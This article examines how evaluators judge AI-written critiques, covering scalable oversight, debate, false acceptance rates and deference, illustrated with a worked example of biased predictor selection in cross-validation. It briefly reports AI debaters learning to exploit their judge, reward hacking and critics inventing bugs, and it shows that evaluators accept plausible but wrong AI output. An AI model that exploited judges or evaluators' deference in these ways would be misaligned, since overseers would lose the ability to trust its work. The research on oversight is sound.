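# Metacomprehension accuracy and testing whether an evaluator understood a critique

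## How evaluators use AI-written critiques

Metacomprehension is a reader's judgment of how well they have understood a text. It has become a practical concern in AI evaluation because evaluators, the people who judge AI outputs, increasingly read critiques as they do so. A critique is a written explanation of a claimed flaw in an AI's output, usually by another AI. Evaluators can agree with a critique because they understood the flaw or because they trusted the critic, and they often cannot tell which.

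### Why evaluators receive critiques

Much of language model training depends on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they rated highly. If raters regularly approve answers that look right but are wrong, training makes the model produce more of them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave this danger as a reason for building models that write critiques.

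The danger grows as models take on harder work, because a rater who could not have written a program or an economic analysis will often miss what is wrong with it. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate on their own. Critiques are among the simplest remedies. A second model, or the same model run again, writes down what is wrong with the answer, and the rater checks that criticism instead of searching the whole answer for flaws.

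Using AI-written critiques this way assumes that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. This is clearly true for some tasks, such as 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that Saunders and colleagues used as a test task. The puzzle lists many short clauses, each with three true-or-false terms, and the goal is to find values that make every clause true. Finding them can take a long search. A critique of a wrong answer only has to name one clause that the values leave false, and a reader can confirm it by looking up three values.

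Most critiques are harder to check than a 3-SAT clause. An evaluator has to know a story to confirm that a summary leaves out its main event. Saunders and colleagues conceded that some tasks may have no easier checking task. For example, the question of how to solve climate change leads to complex economic questions, which may lead back to predictions about the climate. They also warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a poor one. An evaluator can agree with a critique that is hard to check as easily as with one that is simple to check.

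### The first experiments

In its 2022 experiments, OpenAI gave hired labelers a passage, a question about some aspect of it and a summary that answered the question. The labelers were told to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could think of, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Some summaries came from a model, some from people who did the task honestly, and some from people who had deliberately added a flaw that was hard to detect. In half of the conditions, labelers also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, ranked by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. They could adopt any of these with a click and then edit the wording.

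Labelers who had help from a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the critiques they submitted came from the model's list, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as labelers without help found in total, so they must have written roughly half as many of their own. Some of that drop is harmless, since labelers don't need to write out a critique the model has already listed. Labelers with help also found something to criticise in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for those without help, and gave them a lower average rating (4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6). The largest increase was in minor flaws, with smaller increases in major and critical ones.

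To test whether labelers shown eight ready-made critiques would accept false ones, Saunders and colleagues went back to the people who had written the misleading summaries and so knew what was wrong with them. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged nearly the same share of the labelers' critiques valid in both cases, 71% with help and 73% without. This is good evidence that the model's critiques helped, but weaker evidence that labelers screened them well. The writers judged more than a quarter of the critiques that assisted labelers endorsed to be invalid. Because assisted labelers also submitted more critiques overall, the number of invalid ones per summary rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 by the paper's figures.

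Critiques may also leave out flaws that the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to say whether an answer contained flaws and to write a critique of it. They then compared two ways of picking the better of two answers to the same question, using either the model's yes-or-no score or the severity, as judged by people, of the flaws its critiques named. On summaries, the yes-or-no score did better, and its lead did not shrink in larger models. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, however, the critiques did better, and the score's lead on summaries may have come partly from irrelevant cues, such as the writing style of a careless labeler. Still, an evaluator has no good reason to assume that a critique lists every flaw.

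In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended the use of AI-written critiques to computer code, which was closer to what people were using ChatGPT for. They trained a critic model, CriticGPT, largely on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs, so that each critique could be rated against a known flaw. They used inserted bugs partly because contractors might struggle to judge critiques that made obscure claims. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but the model also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with the critic wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone and invented fewer bugs than the critic alone.

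In the same study, the critic reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor re-examined the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated flawless answers without a critique, they found such a problem in 6% of cases. The discovery of real errors explains only part of this gap, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers and the contractors in the first group had just read an argument that the answer was bad.

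### Critiques and debate in 2025 and 2026

Research since then has often put critiques inside a larger procedure called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 human judgments. Judges chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, first on their own and then after reading the AI arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve it (51.3% before, 48.8% after), though the consultant had to argue for the false statement in half of the runs, which is harsher than most real advice. A lone critique resembles consultancy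 in that the evaluator hears only one side, with no opponent to point out its errors.

In many current experiments the judge is an AI whose verdicts are meant to serve as the reward in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model propose answers to programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether each answer was correct. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers, and a single critique without rebuttals gave most of the benefit. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. The judges in those pairings also checked the answer far less often when they had a critique, even though they could see the full problem and answer, and treated the critic's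 opinion as testimony to summarise. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are few.

Researchers have also begun training models with debate. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which models earn high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring. In the other, it improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

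Outside training, the arrangement is usually simpler. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the typical overseer of a deployed system as one person who decides whether to accept one model's answer. Its formal guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to make the checks easier by having AI systems reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simple points that a weaker judge can verify. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) looks at the system in which volunteers write and rate corrections to social media posts. It proposes that one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters do not judge the note by how persuasive it sounds.

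*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small test in which four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The study raises the possibility that the critique anchored its readers, pulling their ratings toward its own view. Four ratings of one paper are too few to show whether it did, and readers who share one source would tend to agree anyway.

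It is hard to tell how much the leading AI companies use these methods in their own work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using debate or a similar oversight protocol in production. They did find many examples of AI checking AI in a looser sense. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, Anthropic includes automatic reviews among its safeguards, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of a model to read the first one's output. Bodkin and colleagues argue that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it without AI help.

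### An example: choosing predictors before testing them

A case from statistics shows how a critique can be short, correct and easy to accept without understanding. Suppose an AI system analyses data on 50 people, 25 with a disease and 25 without, and has 5,000 measurements, or predictors, for each person. Unknown to anyone, all 5,000 are random noise unrelated to the disease, so any classifier built from them has a true error rate of 50%. The AI picks the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with disease status, builds a classifier from them, then tests it by cross-validation and reports an error rate of about 3%.

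Cross-validation estimates how often a classifier will be wrong on new cases. It splits the available cases into groups, trains the classifier on all groups but one, and measures its error rate on the group left out. It repeats this until each group has been left out once, then averages the error rates.

The numbers come from section 7.10.2 of *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (second edition, 2009), a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. They simulated this analysis 50 times, using a classifier that gives each new case the label of the most similar known case, and got an average cross-validated error of 3%. *wrong cv* (2019), a web page that reproduces the passage, repeats the simulation in code and gets 1.8%. *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford University course notes, describes a variant with 200 people and 1,000 genes that also gives 3%.

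The AI's mistake is to select the predictors before cross-validation begins. In a sample of 50, some unrelated predictors will correlate fairly well with the labels by chance, and among 5,000 of them about 100 will have a correlation stronger than 0.33 in either direction. The AI's first step picks out these predictors using correlations computed from all 50 people, including those whom cross-validation later leaves out. The labels of the left-out people have therefore already shaped the classifier before it is tested on them. The remedy is to repeat the selection inside each round of cross-validation, using only the people who are not left out. This raises the error in *wrong cv* to 52.8%, about what is expected when the predictors are unrelated to the labels. The textbook allows an analyst to narrow down the predictors beforehand only by a criterion that ignores the labels, such as keeping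 the 1,000 that vary most from person to person.

Specialists make this mistake too. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman had seen it many times in leading journals, and the lecture slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* discuss a related case from a 2002 breast cancer study. The researchers selected 70 of 4,918 genes by their correlation with the outcomes of 78 patients. In a statistical model comparing the resulting predictor with ordinary clinical measures on the same patients, the predictor gets a weight of 4.1. The weight falls to 1.5 when each patient's score comes from genes selected without that patient's outcome.

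Suppose a critic model reads the AI's analysis and writes one sentence: "The selection of the 100 predictors used the labels of the held-out cases." The critique is true, and it is enough to overturn the result. Two evaluators, Ruth and Daniel, receive the analysis and the critique. Both mark the critique "valid" on the rating form, but only Ruth understands why it matters. She sees that the 3% doesn't show how well the classifier would do on new patients, and that the analyst has to redo the selection inside each round of cross-validation. Daniel accepts the critique because it sounds like a violation of a rule he remembers, that test data should stay separate from training data. He could not explain why selecting the predictors first is a problem when the cross-validation that followed used the textbook procedure and tested every case on a classifier trained without that case.

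## What an evaluator's agreement shows

Ruth and Daniel ticked the same box, so no one can tell from their agreement which of them understood the critique. Acceptance is an evaluator's agreement that a critique is right, whatever the reason. The term also covers agreement with an AI's answer, which most of the relevant experiments have measured.

### Two acceptance rates

A wrong critique would help to tell Ruth and Daniel apart. Suppose a second AI analysis keeps the 1,000 predictors that vary most from person to person, ignoring who has the disease, and then runs cross-validation. The critic model outputs the same objection as before, that the selection used the labels of the held-out cases. This time the objection is false, because the selection used no labels. Ruth would probably reject it, but Daniel, who judges a critique by whether it sounds like a rule he knows, would probably mark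 it "valid" again.

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers or wrong critiques that an evaluator accepts as right. A low rate proves little by itself, since an evaluator who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. It has to be compared with the share of right answers or critiques that the same evaluator accepts. The difference between the two rates measures how well the evaluator separates right from wrong. A difference of zero means that acceptance is unrelated to correctness, and a difference of 100 percentage points means that the evaluator accepts everything that is right and nothing that is wrong.

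The overall rate of agreement can hide this difference. Suppose 80 of 100 critiques are right. One evaluator accepts those 80 and rejects the other 20. Another accepts 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, which is 80% of each. Both accepted 80 critiques, but the difference is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. Overall accuracy can also overstate how well an evaluator tells right critiques from wrong ones, because someone who accepts all 100 without reading them is correct about 80.

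To measure both rates, researchers need material they already know to be correct or incorrect. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the outputs of an AI system that judges teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the outputs. The experts let 90% of the correct outputs and 56% of the planted errors pass, a difference of 34 percentage points.

Anything that makes evaluators more willing to agree tends to raise both rates. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates this willingness (the criterion) from the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart (discriminability). *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies it to 14 AI judges. Plausible explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate by about 11 points for correct answers and by a similar amount for wrong ones. By contrast, in *Beyond Accuracy*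 (2026), elaborate records of how a task was carried out led some AI overseers to reject correct work, though they missed no more errors. Both results concern AI judges, and people may respond differently. Still, they show why an experiment should report both rates, because a change in agreement may reflect only a change in willingness.

### Following a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned an OpenAI language model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final probability. The researchers had already asked the model the same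 questions directly, and chose each participant's four so that the model had answered exactly three correctly.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them.

The study measured changes in belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds a person gives an answer. On average, belief moved towards the model's direct answer by 1.51 when that answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. Right answers moved people more, but wrong answers still changed their beliefs considerably.

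The two acceptance rates can be calculated from the published figures. Each participant saw one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 got that question right anyway. The false acceptance rate was therefore at most about 62%, since some of the others may have finished undecided, at exactly 50%. The overall accuracy implies that participants accepted about 82% of the model's right answers, a difference of roughly 20 points.

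Some of those 72 successes did not depend on the participant's judgment. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had supported the correct answer in that conversation, so the participant could succeed by agreeing with it. Another 12 resulted from things like mistaken clicks and lucky guesses. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Those 40 are about one in five of the cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong.

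Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation began. They moved less towards the model's direct answer (1.07 in log-odds, against 1.60 for the others) and did better on the questions it had got wrong, though the second finding came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that read the arguments also had a worse Brier score, which penalises confidence in wrong answers and hesitancy about right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's greater trust in the model, which was right three times in four. People can therefore score better by being credulous when most of the material is correct.

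Participants in Study 2 had far more opportunity to check the answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. After the research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also held in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer. Half of the freelancers received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but they were no more accurate (73%, against 74% without the list). A separate group of ten people who researched the questions with no AI help also averaged 73%, and the best two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

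One question illustrates how research might strengthen a wrong belief. Participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences, differing by a single word, better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 began its argument by translating the opening words, which both sentences share, and in its list it suggested verifying that translation. Someone who did so would find the translation correct and might trust the argument more, even though the shared words could not help decide between the sentences. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

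### What explanations change

Participants in both studies received arguments along with answers, so the results cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of seeing the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the two. Its participants were high school graduates who knew some science but would struggle with the test problems, which came from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged an AI's answers to eight problems, four of which the AI had answered correctly, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

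Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other groups each also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation giving reasons for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report the recall and precision of people's judgments in each condition. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because there were as many wrong answers as right ones, we can calculate the false acceptance rate from these two figures. When shown only the answer, people accepted 60.9% of the right answers, and 53.3% of the answers they accepted were right. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, they therefore accepted about 114, of which about 53 were wrong, so the false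 acceptance rate was about 53%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The paper also lists both rates directly, and its figures are within a point and a half of these.

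Palod and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2, while the one-sided explanation raised them by 14 and 5. People given either one told right from wrong better than people who saw only the answer. The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group without any explanation, at 47.3%. The two-sided explanation had the lowest false acceptance rate, but people who saw it accepted right answers only 21 points more often than wrong ones, which was no better than with the trace.

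Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so its standard error is roughly 5 points, and the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 7. The rise in false acceptance from 53% to 58% could easily be due to chance, and even the larger gap between one-sided explanations (58%) and two-sided ones (47%) might be. The increases of 14 and 15 points in the acceptance of right answers are less likely to be due to chance, but they are still uncertain because each person contributed several judgments.

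A larger experiment found the pattern that Palod and colleagues describe. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a person's income was above a certain level or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not improve people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

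The type of task may account for the disagreement. An explanation of an exam answer sets out steps, and a reader who knows some mathematics may notice a wrong one. An explanation of why a student will probably pass can be sensible even if the student then fails, so reading it closely would not show that the prediction was wrong.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also found that the task mattered. They used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and fixed the AI's accuracy at 60%. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and replaced 27.5% of its wrong ones with the correct choice. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and their overall accuracy reached 72.5%, well above the AI's. On visual puzzles,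 such explanations did not improve accuracy. In a separate study, 27 people solved these puzzles in stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation, but their confidence rose only at the last stage. The LSAT result is the clearest evidence here that explanations can help people catch errors, but it comes from only 20 people per condition, and they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

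### Which kinds of help mislead when the AI is wrong

A written critique usually combines a verdict, reasoning and some evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated these parts. They asked people to rate whether single sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and given a judgment with a confidence score. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it. A "debate" group saw two full outputs arguing for opposite judgments.

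The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Raters working alone were correct on 61.5% of the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong. On nearly all the rest, they must have made the same mistake without having seen its judgment. Agreement with a wrong answer is therefore not always a sign of deference, and the fact-checker's help is harmful only if raters do worse with it than without it.

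On sentences where the fact-checker was wrong, seeing its evidence, reasoning and judgment together cut the odds of a correct rating by about half, with or without the confidence score. Seeing the judgment and confidence score without the reasoning cut the odds by about 30%. The researchers found no significant harm from the judgment alone, evidence alone, search results alone, debate, or any other form of help that left out the judgment. But one of these nonsignificant effects was almost as large as the harm from the judgment with confidence, so the boundary between harmful and harmless help is less sharp than these results suggest.

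Evidence alone was the only form of help that improved ratings when the fact-checker was right (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) without making them worse when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%). Search results alone and debate made no significant difference in either case, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored them. The debate display was also twice as long as any other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers some support for the importance of evidence, because people using an AI fact-checker gave most weight to the evidence behind its output, whether or not they also had explanations.

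The full package helped most when the fact-checker was right, raising accuracy to as much as 86%, and did the most harm when it was wrong. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not remove the harm. Critiques have the same components as the package, so they may carry the same risk. In a later round, when unaided raters had become more accurate with practice, evidence alone no longer brought a significant benefit, and the package with judgments and confidence lowered accuracy overall.

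### When deference is reasonable

An evaluator who accepts critiques without working through them may still be acting sensibly. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the "track-record" argument, which he draws from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, if an authority is reliably more accurate than you are, you are most likely to reach a true belief by adopting its verdict in place of your own reasoning, and mixing the two will tend to make you less accurate. For example, participants in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1 scored 71%, but would have scored 75% by simply copying.

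A little algebra shows when an evaluator's own judgment improves on blanket acceptance. Let *p* be the share of critiques that are right, *a* the share of right critiques that the evaluator accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate. Accepting everything gives an accuracy of *p*. Judging each critique gives *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), which is higher only if

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*).

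The left side is the rate at which the evaluator rejects wrong critiques divided by the rate at which they reject right ones. The right side is the odds that a critique is right. In Study 1, with the model's answers in place of critiques, the left side was about 2.1 and the right side was 3, so deferring to the model worked better. The experts in *EduPanel* were 4.4 times as likely to reject an error as a correct output, so their judgment would do better than accepting every output as long as the AI was right less than about 81% of the time. If an evaluator's skill stays fixed, accepting every critique will therefore work better once the critic is reliable enough.

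The formula weights both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a wrong critique does more harm than rejecting a right one, the left side must be multiplied by the ratio of the first harm to the second. A ratio of 1.5 would have been enough for the participants in Study 1 to do better than accepting every critique.

Deference also depends on knowing how reliable the critic is in the case at hand. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. AI criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often than those of the top-rated human reviewer, who scored 92.3%. But a high average can conceal large differences. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged the problems that AI reviewers reported in papers without planted errors. The panel found 3% of the general objections clearly false,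 but it found 30% of the mathematical objections false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers. An evaluator who trusted the reviewers because of their general objections would be wrong to extend that trust to the mathematical ones.

Lange names four situations in which a person should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI: the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the person has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. He also objects to replacing one's own reasons entirely, because a person who has set them aside is poorly placed to notice any of these situations. He would have people treat an AI's output as one weighty reason among others, though under his rule they still defer when none of the four situations arises. An evaluator needs some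 knowledge of the subject to apply this rule to a critique, because they cannot recognise that a critic has overlooked something without some idea of what matters.

People sometimes answer the questions they know and defer to a model on the rest, which can work well. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people assisted by a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, the results were consistent with this strategy. It works only while people know things that the model does not, so its advantage shrinks as models improve.

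The track-record argument is weakest when the evaluator's job is to check the critic. If the evaluator accepts every critique, its verdicts add nothing to the critiques, and a developer could save money by using the critic alone. The verdicts also can't establish the critic's track record, since they would be just as favourable if the critic were often wrong. An evaluator who always defers lets the critic decide the outcome alone. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* proposes a related rule for human reviewers, that the person who writes a critique should not alone turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject.

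### Ratings of understanding

None of these experiments tested whether people understood the explanations. Some asked people how well they had understood, but the answers were a poor guide to performance. Cohen and colleagues had participants rate their understanding from 1 to 5. Those given a language model's explanations averaged 4.10 for the visual puzzles and 4.40 for the LSAT questions, yet they corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors on the puzzles, compared with 47.5% on the LSAT.

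After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When participants said a reasoning trace had helped, they had accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they said it had not helped, they had accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Because participants answered the question about helpfulness after judging the AI's answer, some may have called a trace helpful only because they had already accepted its answer.

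Even a large difference between the two acceptance rates does not necessarily come from understanding. Some of the successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1 caught the model contradicting itself. A contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer, but a person can notice one without knowing anything about contract law or surgery.

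## What it is to understand a flaw

An evaluator who understands a flaw can say why it is a flaw, what follows from it, and where it would and would not recur. An evaluator without this understanding can still give the same verdict.

### Four states behind one verdict

In the example of the 100 predictors, the critic model's objection was that the selection had used the labels of the held-out cases. At a minimum, an evaluator can believe that the analysis has a flaw. But someone who distrusts any error rate as low as 3% would believe this before reading the critique, and would believe it of a sound analysis too.

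An evaluator can also know about the flaw on the critic's word. If the critic is reliable, this is much like learning from a station employee that the next train arrives at 4:15. The evaluator may even learn the cause this way. Daniel can know that the 3% is misleading because the selection used the held-out labels, yet have no idea how using those labels makes the figure misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts a moral example from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which a person accepts on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims are related.

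Repeating the critique is different again, since Daniel could recite the sentence from memory the next day without believing it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares this to memorising a textbook, which may be enough to pass an exam but not to solve related problems.

Ruth understands why the flaw is a flaw. She can trace the 3% error to chance matches between the noise and everyone's labels, including the label of the person left out. She can therefore work out for herself which changes to the analysis would raise the error and which would make no difference.

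Philosophers disagree about whether a critic can pass on understanding as easily as knowledge. Some argue that each person has to see the connections for themselves. Others point out that a one-word answer, "traffic", can explain why a colleague is late. The answer works because the listener already knows that traffic slows journeys. Similarly, the critic's sentence may explain the flaw to Ruth, who knows what cross-validation is for, but not to Daniel, who knows only a rule about it.

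Understanding may also be possible when luck rules out knowledge on the critic's word. Suppose that nearly every account of a house fire is wrong, and a person happens to consult the one source that correctly attributes it to faulty wiring. According to Hills and the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, that person doesn't know why the house burned down, because they found the right source by luck, but they can still understand why. Other philosophers think that understanding has to meet the same conditions as knowledge. If Hills and Pritchard are right, Ruth could understand a flaw by happening to consult the one reliable critic among many misleading ones. Pritchard still requires a reliable source or method, so for him it would not be enough if an unreliable critic happened to be right.

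### Wording, statements and situation

The psychologist Walter Kintsch, working partly with the linguist Teun van Dijk, distinguished three levels at which readers represent a text in memory. The surface level is the exact wording. The textbase is the set of statements in the text, whatever words express them. The situation model is the reader's mental model of what the text describes, built from those statements and the reader's own knowledge.

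A reader who has only the surface level of the critic's sentence remembers that it contained the phrase "held-out cases". A reader with the textbase knows that someone used labels to select 100 predictors, and that some of those labels belonged to people later used for testing. A reader with a good situation model can picture the 50 people and the thousands of useless measurements, and follow one person's label from the selection into the test.

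An evaluator can believe that the analysis has a flaw without reading the critique, so belief requires none of these levels. To know it on the critic's word, the evaluator needs the textbase, because they have to know what the critic claimed. Reciting the critique takes only the surface level. Paraphrasing it takes the textbase, but Daniel could replace "held-out cases" with "people kept back for testing" and still not see why their labels matter.

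Understanding the flaw requires an accurate situation model. Daniel probably has a situation model in which an analyst breaks a rule about keeping test data separate. It contains nothing about chance correlations, so it cannot help him distinguish a selection that used the labels from one that ignored them. A question will expose this gap only if the evaluator has to work out something the critique does not state.

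### Understanding as a set of abilities

Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) specifies more exactly what such questions should test. On her view, a person who understands why something is so believes the correct explanation and has six abilities. The table applies these abilities to the example and lists the outside checks that sample each one.

| Ability | In the example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow the critic's reasoning from the selection to the misleading 3% | Self-explanation prompt |
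| Explain it in one's own words | Tell a colleague why the 3% is misleading | Teach-back |
| Infer the result from the cause | Told only how the selection was done, conclude that the reported error will be too low | Prediction task |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told that an analyst used everyone's labels to decide which unusual patients to drop, conclude that this error rate is also suspect | Transfer question or prediction task |
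| Infer the cause from the result | Told that a classifier with 3% error fails on new patients, identify the selection as the cause | Self-explanation prompt |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told that another study's classifier failed, find the comparable mistake | Transfer question |

No single check tests every part of understanding a flaw. In teach-back, the evaluator restates the explanation, while in self-explanation, the evaluator gives the reason for a step while reading. Transfer questions and prediction tasks require inferences, which are harder to produce from memory.

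An evaluator who called every early selection step a mistake could get most of the table right without understanding the flaw. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, describes understanding as a grasp of what depends on what, which can be drawn as a map with arrows from causes to effects. When someone nudges a café table and a cup spills, an arrow runs from the nudge to the spill, but none runs from the music or the colour of the cup. A person who understands does more than agree that the map is accurate; they can anticipate which changes would alter the outcome and which would not. A test of Ruth and Daniel therefore has to include cases like the selection by variance, where the flaw does not occur.

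*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) also treats understanding as an ability, which people can show by controlling a thing, predicting its behaviour or explaining it. Ylikoski adds that understanding comes in degrees, and that people understand a thing better when they can answer more questions, and more varied ones, about it. People who show understanding in one of these ways may fail to show it in another, since some predict well but state the wrong rule.

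Researchers who study explanations of AI systems have taken up the same idea. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) aims for a conception of understanding that experiments can measure, and sorts the relevant abilities into six clusters: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. The abilities a person needs depend on their role. If an AI system ranks job applicants, a rejected applicant may want to know why they were rejected, whereas the developer needs to know how the code produces all the results.

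An evaluator of the 3% result would have to judge whether the figure can be trusted and predict what a corrected analysis would show. Repairing the code, or designing a study that avoids the problem, would be evidence of deeper understanding, but a verdict doesn't require either. Recognising what the words mean is not enough, and Speith and colleagues describe it as often undemanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) turns their account into a formal condition, under which a person understands something if they have "one or several understanding-related abilities". Read literally, this condition would count Daniel as understanding the flaw as soon as he recognised what the critique meant, so a usable standard has to name the required abilities in advance.

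Some philosophers object that ordinary knowledge also involves abilities, so the abilities involved in understanding are not special. Even if they are right, Ruth can do things that Daniel cannot, and a test can detect the difference.

### The feeling of understanding

It would be much cheaper to ask evaluators whether they understood. The philosopher J. D. Trout gives reasons to distrust their answers. The argument of Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, can be set out in five steps:

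1. People are systematically overconfident, and once they know an outcome they overestimate how predictable it was.
2. The feeling of understanding is a kind of confidence that a question has received a good answer, and hindsight strengthens it.
3. Overconfidence and hindsight affect people whether or not the explanation is true.
4. False theories have often produced the feeling, as Ptolemy's astronomy and Galen's medicine did.
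5. The feeling alone is therefore no evidence that an explanation is right or that the person understands.

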